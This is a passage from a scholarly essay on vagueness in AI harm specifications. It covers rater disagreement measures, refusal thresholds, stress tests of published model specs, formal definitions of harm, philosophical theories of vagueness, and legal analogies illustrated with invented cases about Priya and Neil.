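- *Missing information.* The raters don't know why Priya is no longer invited. Six assume that her classmates keep excluding her, and four assume that the car is too small.
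- *Two groups.* All ten know the background. Six count any deliberate exclusion as harmful, and four count only threats and insults.
- *A borderline case for everyone.* All ten know the background and use the same definition, but each finds the message neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. Since they have to choose, each says "harmful" with a probability of 0.6.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, provide a formula that separates some of these. Let *x*ₖ be the probability that rater *k* calls the message harmful, and let *x̄* be the average over all raters. Two verdicts drawn independently from the pool conflict with probability 2*x̄*(1 − *x̄*). Doubling this gives a score from 0 to 1, which splits into two parts:

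4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*) = average of 4*x*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ) + 4*s*²

The average measures how undecided individual raters are. The last term measures how much raters differ from one another, where *s*² is the variance of the *x*ₖ. The parts differ across the three situations, but their total is always 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96.

| | Missing information | Two groups | Borderline for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided within raters | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
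| Difference between raters | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| After everyone learns the background | nearly all agree | still about 6 to 4 | still about 6 to 4 |
| After everyone adopts one definition | still split | nearly all agree | still about 6 to 4 |

One round of yes-or-no votes cannot show how much of the score comes from indecision and how much from differences between raters. Dong and colleagues ask each rater whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and count a rater who gives the same answer to both questions as 0.5. If eight raters are undecided in this sense and two firmly say "harmful", the average is again 0.6, but indecision contributes 0.80 to the score and differences between raters contribute 0.16.

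The formula cannot identify missing information, though. If raters fill the gap with firm but different assumptions, they look like two groups. If they know they are guessing, the case looks borderline. The developer has to supply the background and ask the raters again. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 workflow by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang that applies this idea. Adding context reduced individual raters' uncertainty, and having raters deliberate reduced disagreement between them. Using one remedy for both problems tended to improve one and worsen the other.

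These measurements are expensive, so developers may want to use language models in place of human raters. Dong and colleagues tested this on 20 university policies about speech, which ranged from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to a version of the legal test for incitement to violence. Thirty American adults, divided evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, applied each policy to 20 cases based on real campus controversies. A language model did the same while playing characters such as a student activist and a university administrator. The human and simulated rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a moderate correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. Simulated raters may help to find badly worded rules, but they can't yet replace human raters.

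The study also bears on the common defence that vague rules are useful because people who disagree about details can all accept them. In four public consultations, one in Taiwan and three in Austria, more ambiguous statements did not win more support across opposing groups. In a British experiment, ambiguous statements mainly turned strong agreement into mild agreement. These data come from online discussions and show only correlations, so vague wording might still help negotiators drafting an AI company's principles.

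### From a probability to an action

The trained model gives Priya's message a probability *p* = 0.6 of being harmful, and the system has to write the message or refuse. Let *A* be the loss from writing a harmful message and *B* the loss from refusing a harmless one. Refusing has the lower expected loss when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*). If writing a harmful message is four times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold is 0.2. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if refusing a harmless message is three times as bad, it is 0.75. The system refuses to write Priya's message under either of the lower thresholds, but writes it if the threshold is 0.75.

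This calculation treats 0.6 as the chance that the message is harmful, which best fits the case where information is missing. If the raters belong to two groups, 0.6 is the share of people with one view, and the threshold works more like a voting rule.

Any threshold gives the system a sharp line. In a series of messages to Priya, each barely more hurtful than the last, there is a first one that the system refuses to write. An age of majority of 18 is equally sharp, but a legislature chose it, while nobody chose which message the system would refuse first. Where the line falls depends on the labels, the training and the threshold, and it may move when the company retrains the model.

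A developer can add a middle option, so that the system might write messages below 0.3, refuse those above 0.8, and otherwise ask the user a question or pass the request to a person. A question about the trip might settle the case if the raters only lacked information, but if they belong to two groups, somebody has to choose a policy. Majority labels undermine this arrangement by pushing the probabilities of divided cases out of the middle range. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a method, described by Dave Willner, that does not depend on such probabilities. A model applies several paraphrases of the same content policy to a case. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the case as borderline and sends it back to the people who wrote the policy.

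### Published specifications under stress

Developers also publish longer documents describing how models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that these documents don't settle. They started from a list of 3,307 values and used language models to write requests that set two values against each other. In one example, a user asks for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, without any moral lesson. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. In more than 70,000 cases, the models' scores differed substantially.

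Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, at the time the only detailed specification a company had published. Three judge models read the whole document and decided whether each answer complied. An answer failed if most judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five answers failed for 9.7% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least.

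When five very different answers all break the same document, Zhang and colleagues take this surprising result as a sign that the document is at fault. In such cases, they found principles that contradict each other and wording that can be interpreted in several ways. Contradiction differs from vagueness, because two precise rules can conflict. Zhang and colleagues also found requests for which very different answers all passed, so the document gave no guidance about which was better.

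The rates depend a lot on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and if one judge's objection is enough for an answer to fail, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%. The comparison between high and low disagreement is therefore more informative than either figure. The study also has the same difficulty with unclear cases as the specifications it tests.

Anthropic's newer constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than the 2023 list of rules did. It lists considerations for the model to weigh, such as how likely, severe and reversible a harm is and how many people it would affect. It also includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These are meant for flagrant cases, and the model uses overall judgement in less clear ones, so no one has to find the exact edge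 of each prohibition in advance. But "flagrant" has borderline cases too, and the training process still has to reward one response to Priya's classmate over another.

### Whether models notice an unclear case

A chatbot could recognize that a case is unclear and respond accordingly, instead of giving every case a verdict. Bao and colleagues tested this with 91 invented requests that look routine but contain a hidden difficulty. Objectives such as speed and privacy conflict in 34 of them, people with a legitimate stake disagree in 38, and important information is missing in 19. Four models answered every request, producing 364 responses.

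Only 13.7% of the responses noticed the difficulty and handled it properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. In one failure, a form asked for a film's "Initial Exhibition Date". The film had a festival premiere, a run in cinemas, an online event and a streaming release, and the model confidently entered the date of the online event without asking which one counted. In a success, a city manager asked whether to replace a quiet park with an amphitheatre. The plan had the support of 85% of residents, but elderly and disabled residents feared it would exclude them. The model recommended going ahead only if the plan included quiet zones and accessible paths and the city consulted those residents directly.

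Bao and colleagues designed the requests to expose failures, so the percentages do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. The four models, which included Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, were also older or smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Other language models scored the answers. Three researchers checked 50 of the scores and agreed with 84% of them overall, but with only 71% of those for requests with missing information. The scoring models scored answers too highly when they included a caveat but still made a definite choice, so the true success rate may be lower than reported.

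Two of the categories, missing information and groups that disagree, match explanations of Priya's 0.6. None is specifically for cases that every informed person finds borderline under an agreed definition. The closest are the conflicts between objectives, since it can be unclear how much weight each deserves. The pilot therefore shows that these models often overlook unclear cases, but it provides little evidence of how they handle vagueness in particular.

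### Formulas for harm

In 2022, two groups of researchers defined harm mathematically, which is one way to try to avoid vague words. Both used ideas close to the comparative account, under which an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson define an action's harm as the expected amount by which it leaves a person worse off than a *default action*, chosen by the designer, would have left them. Gains to some people do not cancel losses to others. In their example, half of all patients recover from a disease without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody. Half of the patients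 killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient.

The result depends on the default. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who withholds treatment harms nobody. If the default is treatment 1, withholding it causes an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 deaths per patient, because half of untreated patients die and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those. Richens and his co-authors then have the system maximize expected utility (how good the results are on average) minus λ times expected harm. The designer has to choose both the default and λ, and the formula makes these choices explicit.

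In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern use a *default utility*, a threshold level of well-being. Roughly, an event harms someone only if it causes her to end up below this level when she could have done better. The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit her. If Batman keeps golf clubs that he would otherwise have given to Robin, he harms Robin if the default is Robin's life with the clubs, but not if it is Robin's life without them. The appropriate default can depend on social norms, which may not settle what it is.

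*Quantifying Harm*, which the three published in 2023, extends their definition from whether an event is harmful to how harmful it is, and from one person to many. This requires further choices, such as how to add up harms to different people. The principles that He's and Zhang's teams tested in 2025 are written in ordinary language instead of formulas. A formula applied to Priya's message would need a default for how her classmates should treat her, and the ten raters might split 6 to 4 over that default too.

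## Whether the source of vagueness matters to an AI harm specification

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that the source of vagueness already makes a difference to harm specifications, and that the people who build and criticize AI systems rely on different theories of vagueness, usually without noticing. A developer might conclude that the source makes no difference, because when ten raters split six to four over whether a message is harmful, the split looks the same whether "harmful" is vague because of how people speak, what they know or how things are.

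### Three theories and three kinds of feedback

Dobbe and colleagues match three views of vagueness with standards for judging AI systems and with the kind of feedback that each view favours:

| View of vagueness | Standard | Preferred feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | There is a best choice, even if we are unsure which it is | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| "Ontic incomparabilism" | Value pluralism: no single scheme can rank all human values | Refusing the system |
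| Semantic indeterminism | Fuzziness: communities draw lines in different places | Measuring whether outcomes are fair to different groups |

An engineer who believes there is a hidden fact about what people value will study their choices to find it. Someone who thinks no design could represent all human values may reject a system outright, as Luke Stark did when he compared facial recognition to plutonium. Someone who thinks "fair" means different things to different communities may test a system against several mathematical definitions of fairness.

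This sketch of three research communities is plausible, though Dobbe and colleagues support it with selected examples, not a survey. They mostly describe the pairings between theories of vagueness and feedback as affinities, which is wise because no theory entails the feedback they pair with it.

They say, for instance, that on the epistemicist view more information may help reveal where a boundary lies. But Williamson thinks that humans cannot find the cutoffs by their own powers, so his theory gives no reason to expect preference learning to find them. Epistemicism also doesn't imply that we can rank any two options. An epistemicist can hold that a hearing loss and a hand injury are incomparable, as long as the zone of incomparability has sharp edges. The link between semantic theories and fairness measures is just as weak. The measures are precise, so a developer choosing between them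 faces an ambiguity in "fair" rather than a borderline case.

The middle category combines two different ideas. Dobbe and colleagues first claim that even if we knew everything, we could not show that a heap begins at one grain of sand and not at the next. Semantic theorists would agree, so this claim does not distinguish an ontic view from theirs. Dobbe and colleagues then claim that human values are incommensurable, which is not about vagueness. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, makes this point about jobs that differ in pay and working hours. In an earlier version of their paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) took the three positions from Ruth Chang and called this one simply "value pluralism", which suggests that comparability was their main concern from the start.

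Neither view of vagueness leads to refusing an AI system. Someone who thinks some harms are borderline can accept a system that handles the clear ones well, and an epistemicist can refuse a system because it is clearly harmful.

Dobbe and colleagues also use "vagueness" more broadly than most philosophers do, to mean any lack of shared categories for judging whether a system is safe. The earlier version discusses the American Civil Liberties Union's test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The service wrongly matched members of Congress with arrest photos, and 40% of those it misidentified were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had used a lower confidence threshold than it recommends for such tasks. The two sides disagreed about whose standard should apply, and could have done so even if both standards had been perfectly precise.

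Dobbe and colleagues think that each kind of feedback is incomplete and that developers also need deliberation. They want the people a system affects to be able to object when developers decide what it is for, what it represents, what it optimizes and how it fits into people's lives. If objections persist, not building the system should remain an option. This advice does not depend on the pairings. Deliberation works best when groups disagree, because it gives the losing side a hearing and the decision some authority. If everyone finds the same case borderline, they can use deliberation to agree on a rule, but not to discover an existing answer.

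### An argument that no specification of harm can be complete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete harm specification is impossible, however much data or deliberation goes into it. The argument compares a specification with a *ground truth* *O*, a function that labels every possible state of affairs as harmful or not harmful. *H*(*O*) is the entropy of the ground truth, which measures how uncertain we are about the correct label before we consult the specification. If *I* is the information in the specification, then *I*(*O*; *I*), the *mutual information*, measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever *O* is external to the specification,

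*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*).

Young does not say what the probabilities range over, but we can take them to describe a state picked at random and the specification's verdict on it. If half of all states are harmful, *H*(*O*) is 1 bit. A specification that is always right removes all of this uncertainty, while one that errs at random in 10% of cases removes 0.53 bits and leaves 0.47. Young calls the proportion removed the safety-capability ratio, and the theorem implies that it is always below 1.

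The proof sketch is by contradiction. If the specification removed all the uncertainty, *I* would fully determine *O*. But *O* is external, so it contains information that is not in *I*. Some uncertainty must therefore remain.

The argument depends on what "external" means. If it means that *O* contains information missing from the specification, the first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. If it only means that something other than the specification determines *O*, the first step is false. A law that sets the drinking age at 18 is external to the software in a shop's till, yet a till that checks dates of birth against the number 18 can label every customer correctly, leaving no uncertainty about who may buy alcohol. Young could reply that nobody has written down the standard for harm as a legislature writes down an age. That is true, but it is a fact about harm that the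 information theory does not establish.

Young proposes to test the framework by measuring *H*(*O*) through human disagreement. In one example, people's labels for 1,000 medical triage scenarios have an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system captures 0.4 bits, which leaves a gap of 0.4 bits. But disagreement among raters is different from uncertainty in the ground truth, because raters might disagree about a scenario that has a definite answer, or all agree on the wrong answer.

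Young's *O* gives every state exactly one of two labels, so there is a correct answer for the message to Priya and for every other borderline case. The theorem is therefore not about vagueness. It concerns a possible gap between a specification and an independent standard, which could exist even if the standard were perfectly sharp. Vagueness creates a different problem. If nothing settles whether Darryl may look away for at most 30, 35 or 40 seconds, there are three candidates for *O*. A specification can match any one of them exactly, but no further information would settle whether it has matched the right one.

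Young comes closer to vagueness with *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the possible meanings of a word are spread. If "harm" could mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, and each is equally likely, its semantic entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. But this example involves ambiguity, which a developer can remove by saying which kinds of harm count. Treating precisifications as the possible meanings would require assigning them probabilities, and nobody has found a non-arbitrary way to do that.

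Young conjectures that no system can guarantee alignment with the ground truth if semantic entropy is above zero. In support, Young argues that the entropy of *O* is then also above zero, and concludes that the specification cannot capture all of it. The till is a counterexample to this last step, because there was uncertainty about the customers and the software removed it.

Young acknowledges that the framework could allow for degrees of harm or for several value systems. Much of the practical advice is sensible even without the theorem. Every harm specification so far has had gaps, so developers have good reason to keep human oversight and to build systems that become more cautious when uncertain.

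### A user who gambles more each month

Suppose an assistant pays Neil's bills and can see that he gambles 1% of his £2,000 monthly income. The share rises by one percentage point a month until it reaches 90%. The assistant can warn him, refuse to send money to betting sites, or call his sister, whom he has named as an emergency contact. At 1% it should do none of these, and at 90% it should do at least one. The example is invented, so what each theorist of vagueness would say about it is inferred from their views.

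Some of the advice does not depend on a theory of vagueness. An assistant that looks only for sudden changes will never react, because Neil never gambles more than £20 above the previous month's amount. The specification therefore needs a rule about the level of gambling. The assistant also needs to know about Neil's finances and wellbeing. If rent and food cost him £1,200 a month, his income no longer covers them once he gambles more than 40% of it. That threshold is precise, but harm may begin at a different point, since he may have large savings or may already be lying awake with worry at 20%.

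Suppose the assistant knows all this and 25% still seems borderline. The table compares an epistemicist who follows Williamson, a semantic theorist who thinks the meaning of "harmful" shifts, and an ontic theorist who thinks it is stable.

| | Epistemicist | Semantic theorist | Ontic theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| More facts about Neil | Can narrow the range but not reveal the exact line | Can show that his case is clear after all | Can show that his case is clear after all |
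| More data on how people use "harmful" | Can identify clear cases but not the exact line | Can show whether usage covers his case or leaves it open | Is evidence only if the speakers know something about harm |
| A line that the developer sets at 30% | Replaces a hidden line and may miss it | Makes the word precise in one of several acceptable ways | Gives the assistant a rule but leaves the harm unsettled |
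| Graded responses | Limit the cost of being on the wrong side | Avoid treating an open case as a clear one | Avoid treating an unsettled case as a settled one |

All three theorists can accept a line at 30%, and none should think that drawing it changes how Neil's life is going. The assistant stops his payments whichever theorist is right, but they would give different answers if Neil asked why it stops them at 31% and not at 30%. The epistemicist would say that there is a correct limit but nobody can know whether this is it. The other two would say that nothing makes this limit better than nearby ones.

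To see how graded responses might work, suppose that the probability that Neil's gambling is harmful rises evenly from 0 when he gambles 10% of his income to 1 when he gambles 50%. As with the message to Priya, the assistant should act when this probability exceeds *B*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* is now how bad it would be to miss a needed response and *B* is how bad it would be to respond needlessly.

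- *Warning him.* A missed warning is nine times as bad as a needless one, so the threshold is 0.1. The assistant warns Neil when he gambles more than 14% of his income.
- *Refusing payments.* The two mistakes are equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5. The assistant refuses above 30%.
- *Calling his sister.* A needless call is four times as bad as a missed one, so the threshold is 0.8. The assistant calls above 42%.

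Only the epistemicist can take these numbers as the chance that Neil has crossed a hidden line. A semantic or ontic theorist could instead use the share of precisifications on which the gambling is harmful, and would get the same three thresholds if she averages over them. Caprice permits only options that are best on some precisification, so the assistant may do nothing or call the sister, but it may not choose the warning if no precisification makes that the best option. This difference in behaviour comes from the decision rule, and Williams applies his rule whatever the source of the indeterminacy.

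Whether the assistant should call a relative also depends on more than whether the gambling is harmful. At 90% the harm is clear, but adults may be entitled to harm themselves, and the call reveals something private. The decision may depend on what Neil agreed to when he set up the assistant, which we can't learn from a theory of vagueness.

### Whether more ratings could settle a borderline case

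The source of vagueness is most likely to make a practical difference to how useful data about usage is. Schoenfield's survey objection was that a robust realist should not expect to learn what is permissible from facts about how people use "permissible". Schoenfield does not discuss AI, so applying the objection to rating data is an inference. It also assumes that "harmful" behaves like "permissible". That is open to doubt, because whether gambling makes Neil's life worse seems partly a question about well-being rather than morality.

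Suppose a developer asks 10,000 people whether it is harmful to gamble 25% of one's income in Neil's circumstances. If "harmful" is a shifty word, their verdicts help to determine what it refers to, so a large enough survey could settle whether the word covers the case. If "harmful" is a stable word, the survey shows only what people believe, and the developer should give more weight to people who know about gambling, such as debt counsellors and former gamblers, than to a representative sample of speakers. Now suppose that raters ten years from now apply "harmful" at 15% instead of 25%. If the word is shifty, its meaning may have changed, and the developer can update the labels. If it is stable, the developer should ask whether the new raters have learned something about gambling or have only become stricter.

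This difference arises only in cases that look borderline to the developer although usage in fact covers them. If usage really leaves 25% open, more ratings will not settle the case on a shifty account, but only confirm that it is open. Epistemicists also deny that surveys can locate the cutoff.

The difference also does not depend on whether the vagueness is ontic. Sud describes a stable word whose vagueness is purely semantic, and realists who believe in a single sharp line can treat moral words as stable too. So a developer who wants to know how much ratings can settle should ask whether the word is stable, not where its vagueness comes from.

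A developer convinced that "harmful" is stable still has reasons to collect ratings from ordinary users. People who read a company's policy will understand the word in its usual sense, and they may have a right to influence rules that apply to them. These reasons concern fair notice and authority, so they hold even if the raters have no special insight into harm.

### The same dispute about judges

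Legal theorists have argued for decades about whether theories of vagueness make a practical difference. Timothy Endicott thinks they do. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), he argues that vagueness is a feature of the law itself, not merely of its language, and that it leaves some cases without a single right answer. He reasons that if epistemicism were true, every case under a vague law would have a single right answer, so a legal theorist who accepts that some cases lack one must reject epistemicism.

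The philosopher Stephen Schiffer came to the opposite conclusion. In *A Little Help from Your Friends?* (2001), he recalls accepting an invitation to a symposium on vagueness and law, hoping to apply his own theory of vagueness, but deciding after some homework that such theories "have nothing to offer jurisprudential concerns about vagueness".

Endicott's best-known example supports Schiffer's view better than his own. A law forbids music that causes serious distress to local residents, and a million organizers hold raves, each imperceptibly quieter than the one before, from deafening to barely audible. Weber (2019), in *The relevance of philosophical theories of vagueness to legal interpretation*, considers how a judge would decide this case under five theories. If epistemicism is true, there is a right place to draw the line, but the judge cannot know where it is. If borderline claims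 are neither true nor false, or true to some degree, or true on only some precisifications, she still has to convict or acquit each organizer. If the standard for "serious distress" shifts with the context, she can cite the shift to explain why she treated two consecutive raves differently, but she doesn't learn where to draw the line. On every theory, she should draw it where it seems most appropriate.

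Weber's argument extends easily to an ontic theory, though Weber does not consider one. A judge who thinks the matter has no settled answer in reality must still convict or acquit.

Silk examines a possible counterexample from Scott Soames, in which a judge has to decide whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park covers skateboards. If the meaning of "vehicle" leaves open whether skateboards count, the judge can consult the rule's purpose. She can allow them if the aim was to reduce pollution and ban them if it was to prevent crowding. Soames thinks that an epistemicist must ask whether skateboards most probably already count as vehicles, and give the same answer whatever the rule's purpose. Silk replies that the lawmakers' purpose may be one of the facts about usage that fix what "vehicle" covers. If so, evidence about that purpose can change the epistemicist's verdict too.

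Silk answers Endicott by separating what a word means from what a judge may do with it. Even if a word has a sharp boundary, the law could permit judges to adopt either reading when nobody can know which is correct, so there would be no single right decision. A company could likewise let its assistant either warn Neil or wait while he gambles between 10% and 14% of his income, whether or not the company believes "harmful" has a sharp boundary. It can also state what the warning is for. A wealthy gambler needs no warning if the aim is to keep users out of debt, but he may need one if the aim is to catch compulsive gambling early.

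Weber allows that general facts about vagueness matter in law, even if the choice between theories does not. One such fact is that borderline regions have no clear edges, so "acquit in borderline cases" doesn't tell the judge what to do with every rave. "Warn users whose gambling is borderline harmful" has the same defect. According to Silk, Schiffer also softened his view in 2016, granting that technical work on vagueness may help show what judicial interpretation can and cannot be, for example in debates about whether judges should rely on the text alone. This seems relevant to AI constitutions too, since a model given only a vague text needs some other basis for drawing the line.

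The comparison with judges has limits. An assistant can warn, ask or wait instead of choosing between two verdicts, as a court usually must. A court's decision can also become a binding precedent, but an assistant's response to Neil binds nobody unless its developer decides that it should.

### Refining principles with decided cases

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) proposes giving AI systems something like precedents. Caputo observes that a model trained to do what is "good for humanity" fills in what that means from its training data, in ways that are hard to predict, so he suggests supplementing such principles with human decisions about particular cases, drawn from many contexts and cultures.

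Caputo builds on a method from the University of Washington. Researchers there collected questions from an online legal advice forum and asked experts which features mattered, such as the user's age. A language model then wrote versions of each case that differed in only one of these features, and members of the public judged how an AI should respond to each version. If their judgements change when the user is 18 rather than 17, a model can learn that this age matters without people having to agree on why. When Caputo wrote the essay, mostly in 2024, the team had not yet trained a model on these cases, so the method's effect on model behaviour was untested.

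The main difficulty is that any two cases are alike in countless ways, and the decisions do not show which similarities count. Suppose people decide that the assistant should do no more than warn a user who gambles 25% of his income and has savings, but should refuse payments for a user who gambles 25% and is behind on his rent. Neil gambles 25%, has no savings and pays his rent on time with money his sister lends him, so he resembles both users. Caputo objects to letting experts alone choose the relevant features. He wants the public to discuss the principles, decide difficult cases that a model generates from them, and explain their decisions so that the model can learn from the reasons too.

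Deciding particular cases can shrink the range in which an assistant has no guidance. If people decide that it should warn at 15% and should not warn at 12%, only the cases in between remain open. Epistemicists, semantic theorists and ontic theorists can all welcome this, although they would describe it differently. A semantic theorist may say that the decisions help fix what "harmful" means in the specification. Someone who thinks the word's meaning is stable would say that they fix only what the assistant does, and that a later discovery about gambling could show some of them were mistaken. The developer therefore has a reason to record why people made each decision, so that others can revise it if those reasons turn out to be false.

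Other researchers propose borrowing rules from existing law. *Statutory AI* (2026) has a model criticize and revise its answers using legal provisions instead of newly written principles, and suggests that case-based reasoning could complement this. Legal provisions have more public authority than a company's own list, but many are just as vague. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists the fact that law is ambiguous and contested among the field's open questions, and treats compliance with the law as a minimum standard. It may be legal for Neil to gamble 90% of his income, so the law alone might never give the assistant a reason to warn him.
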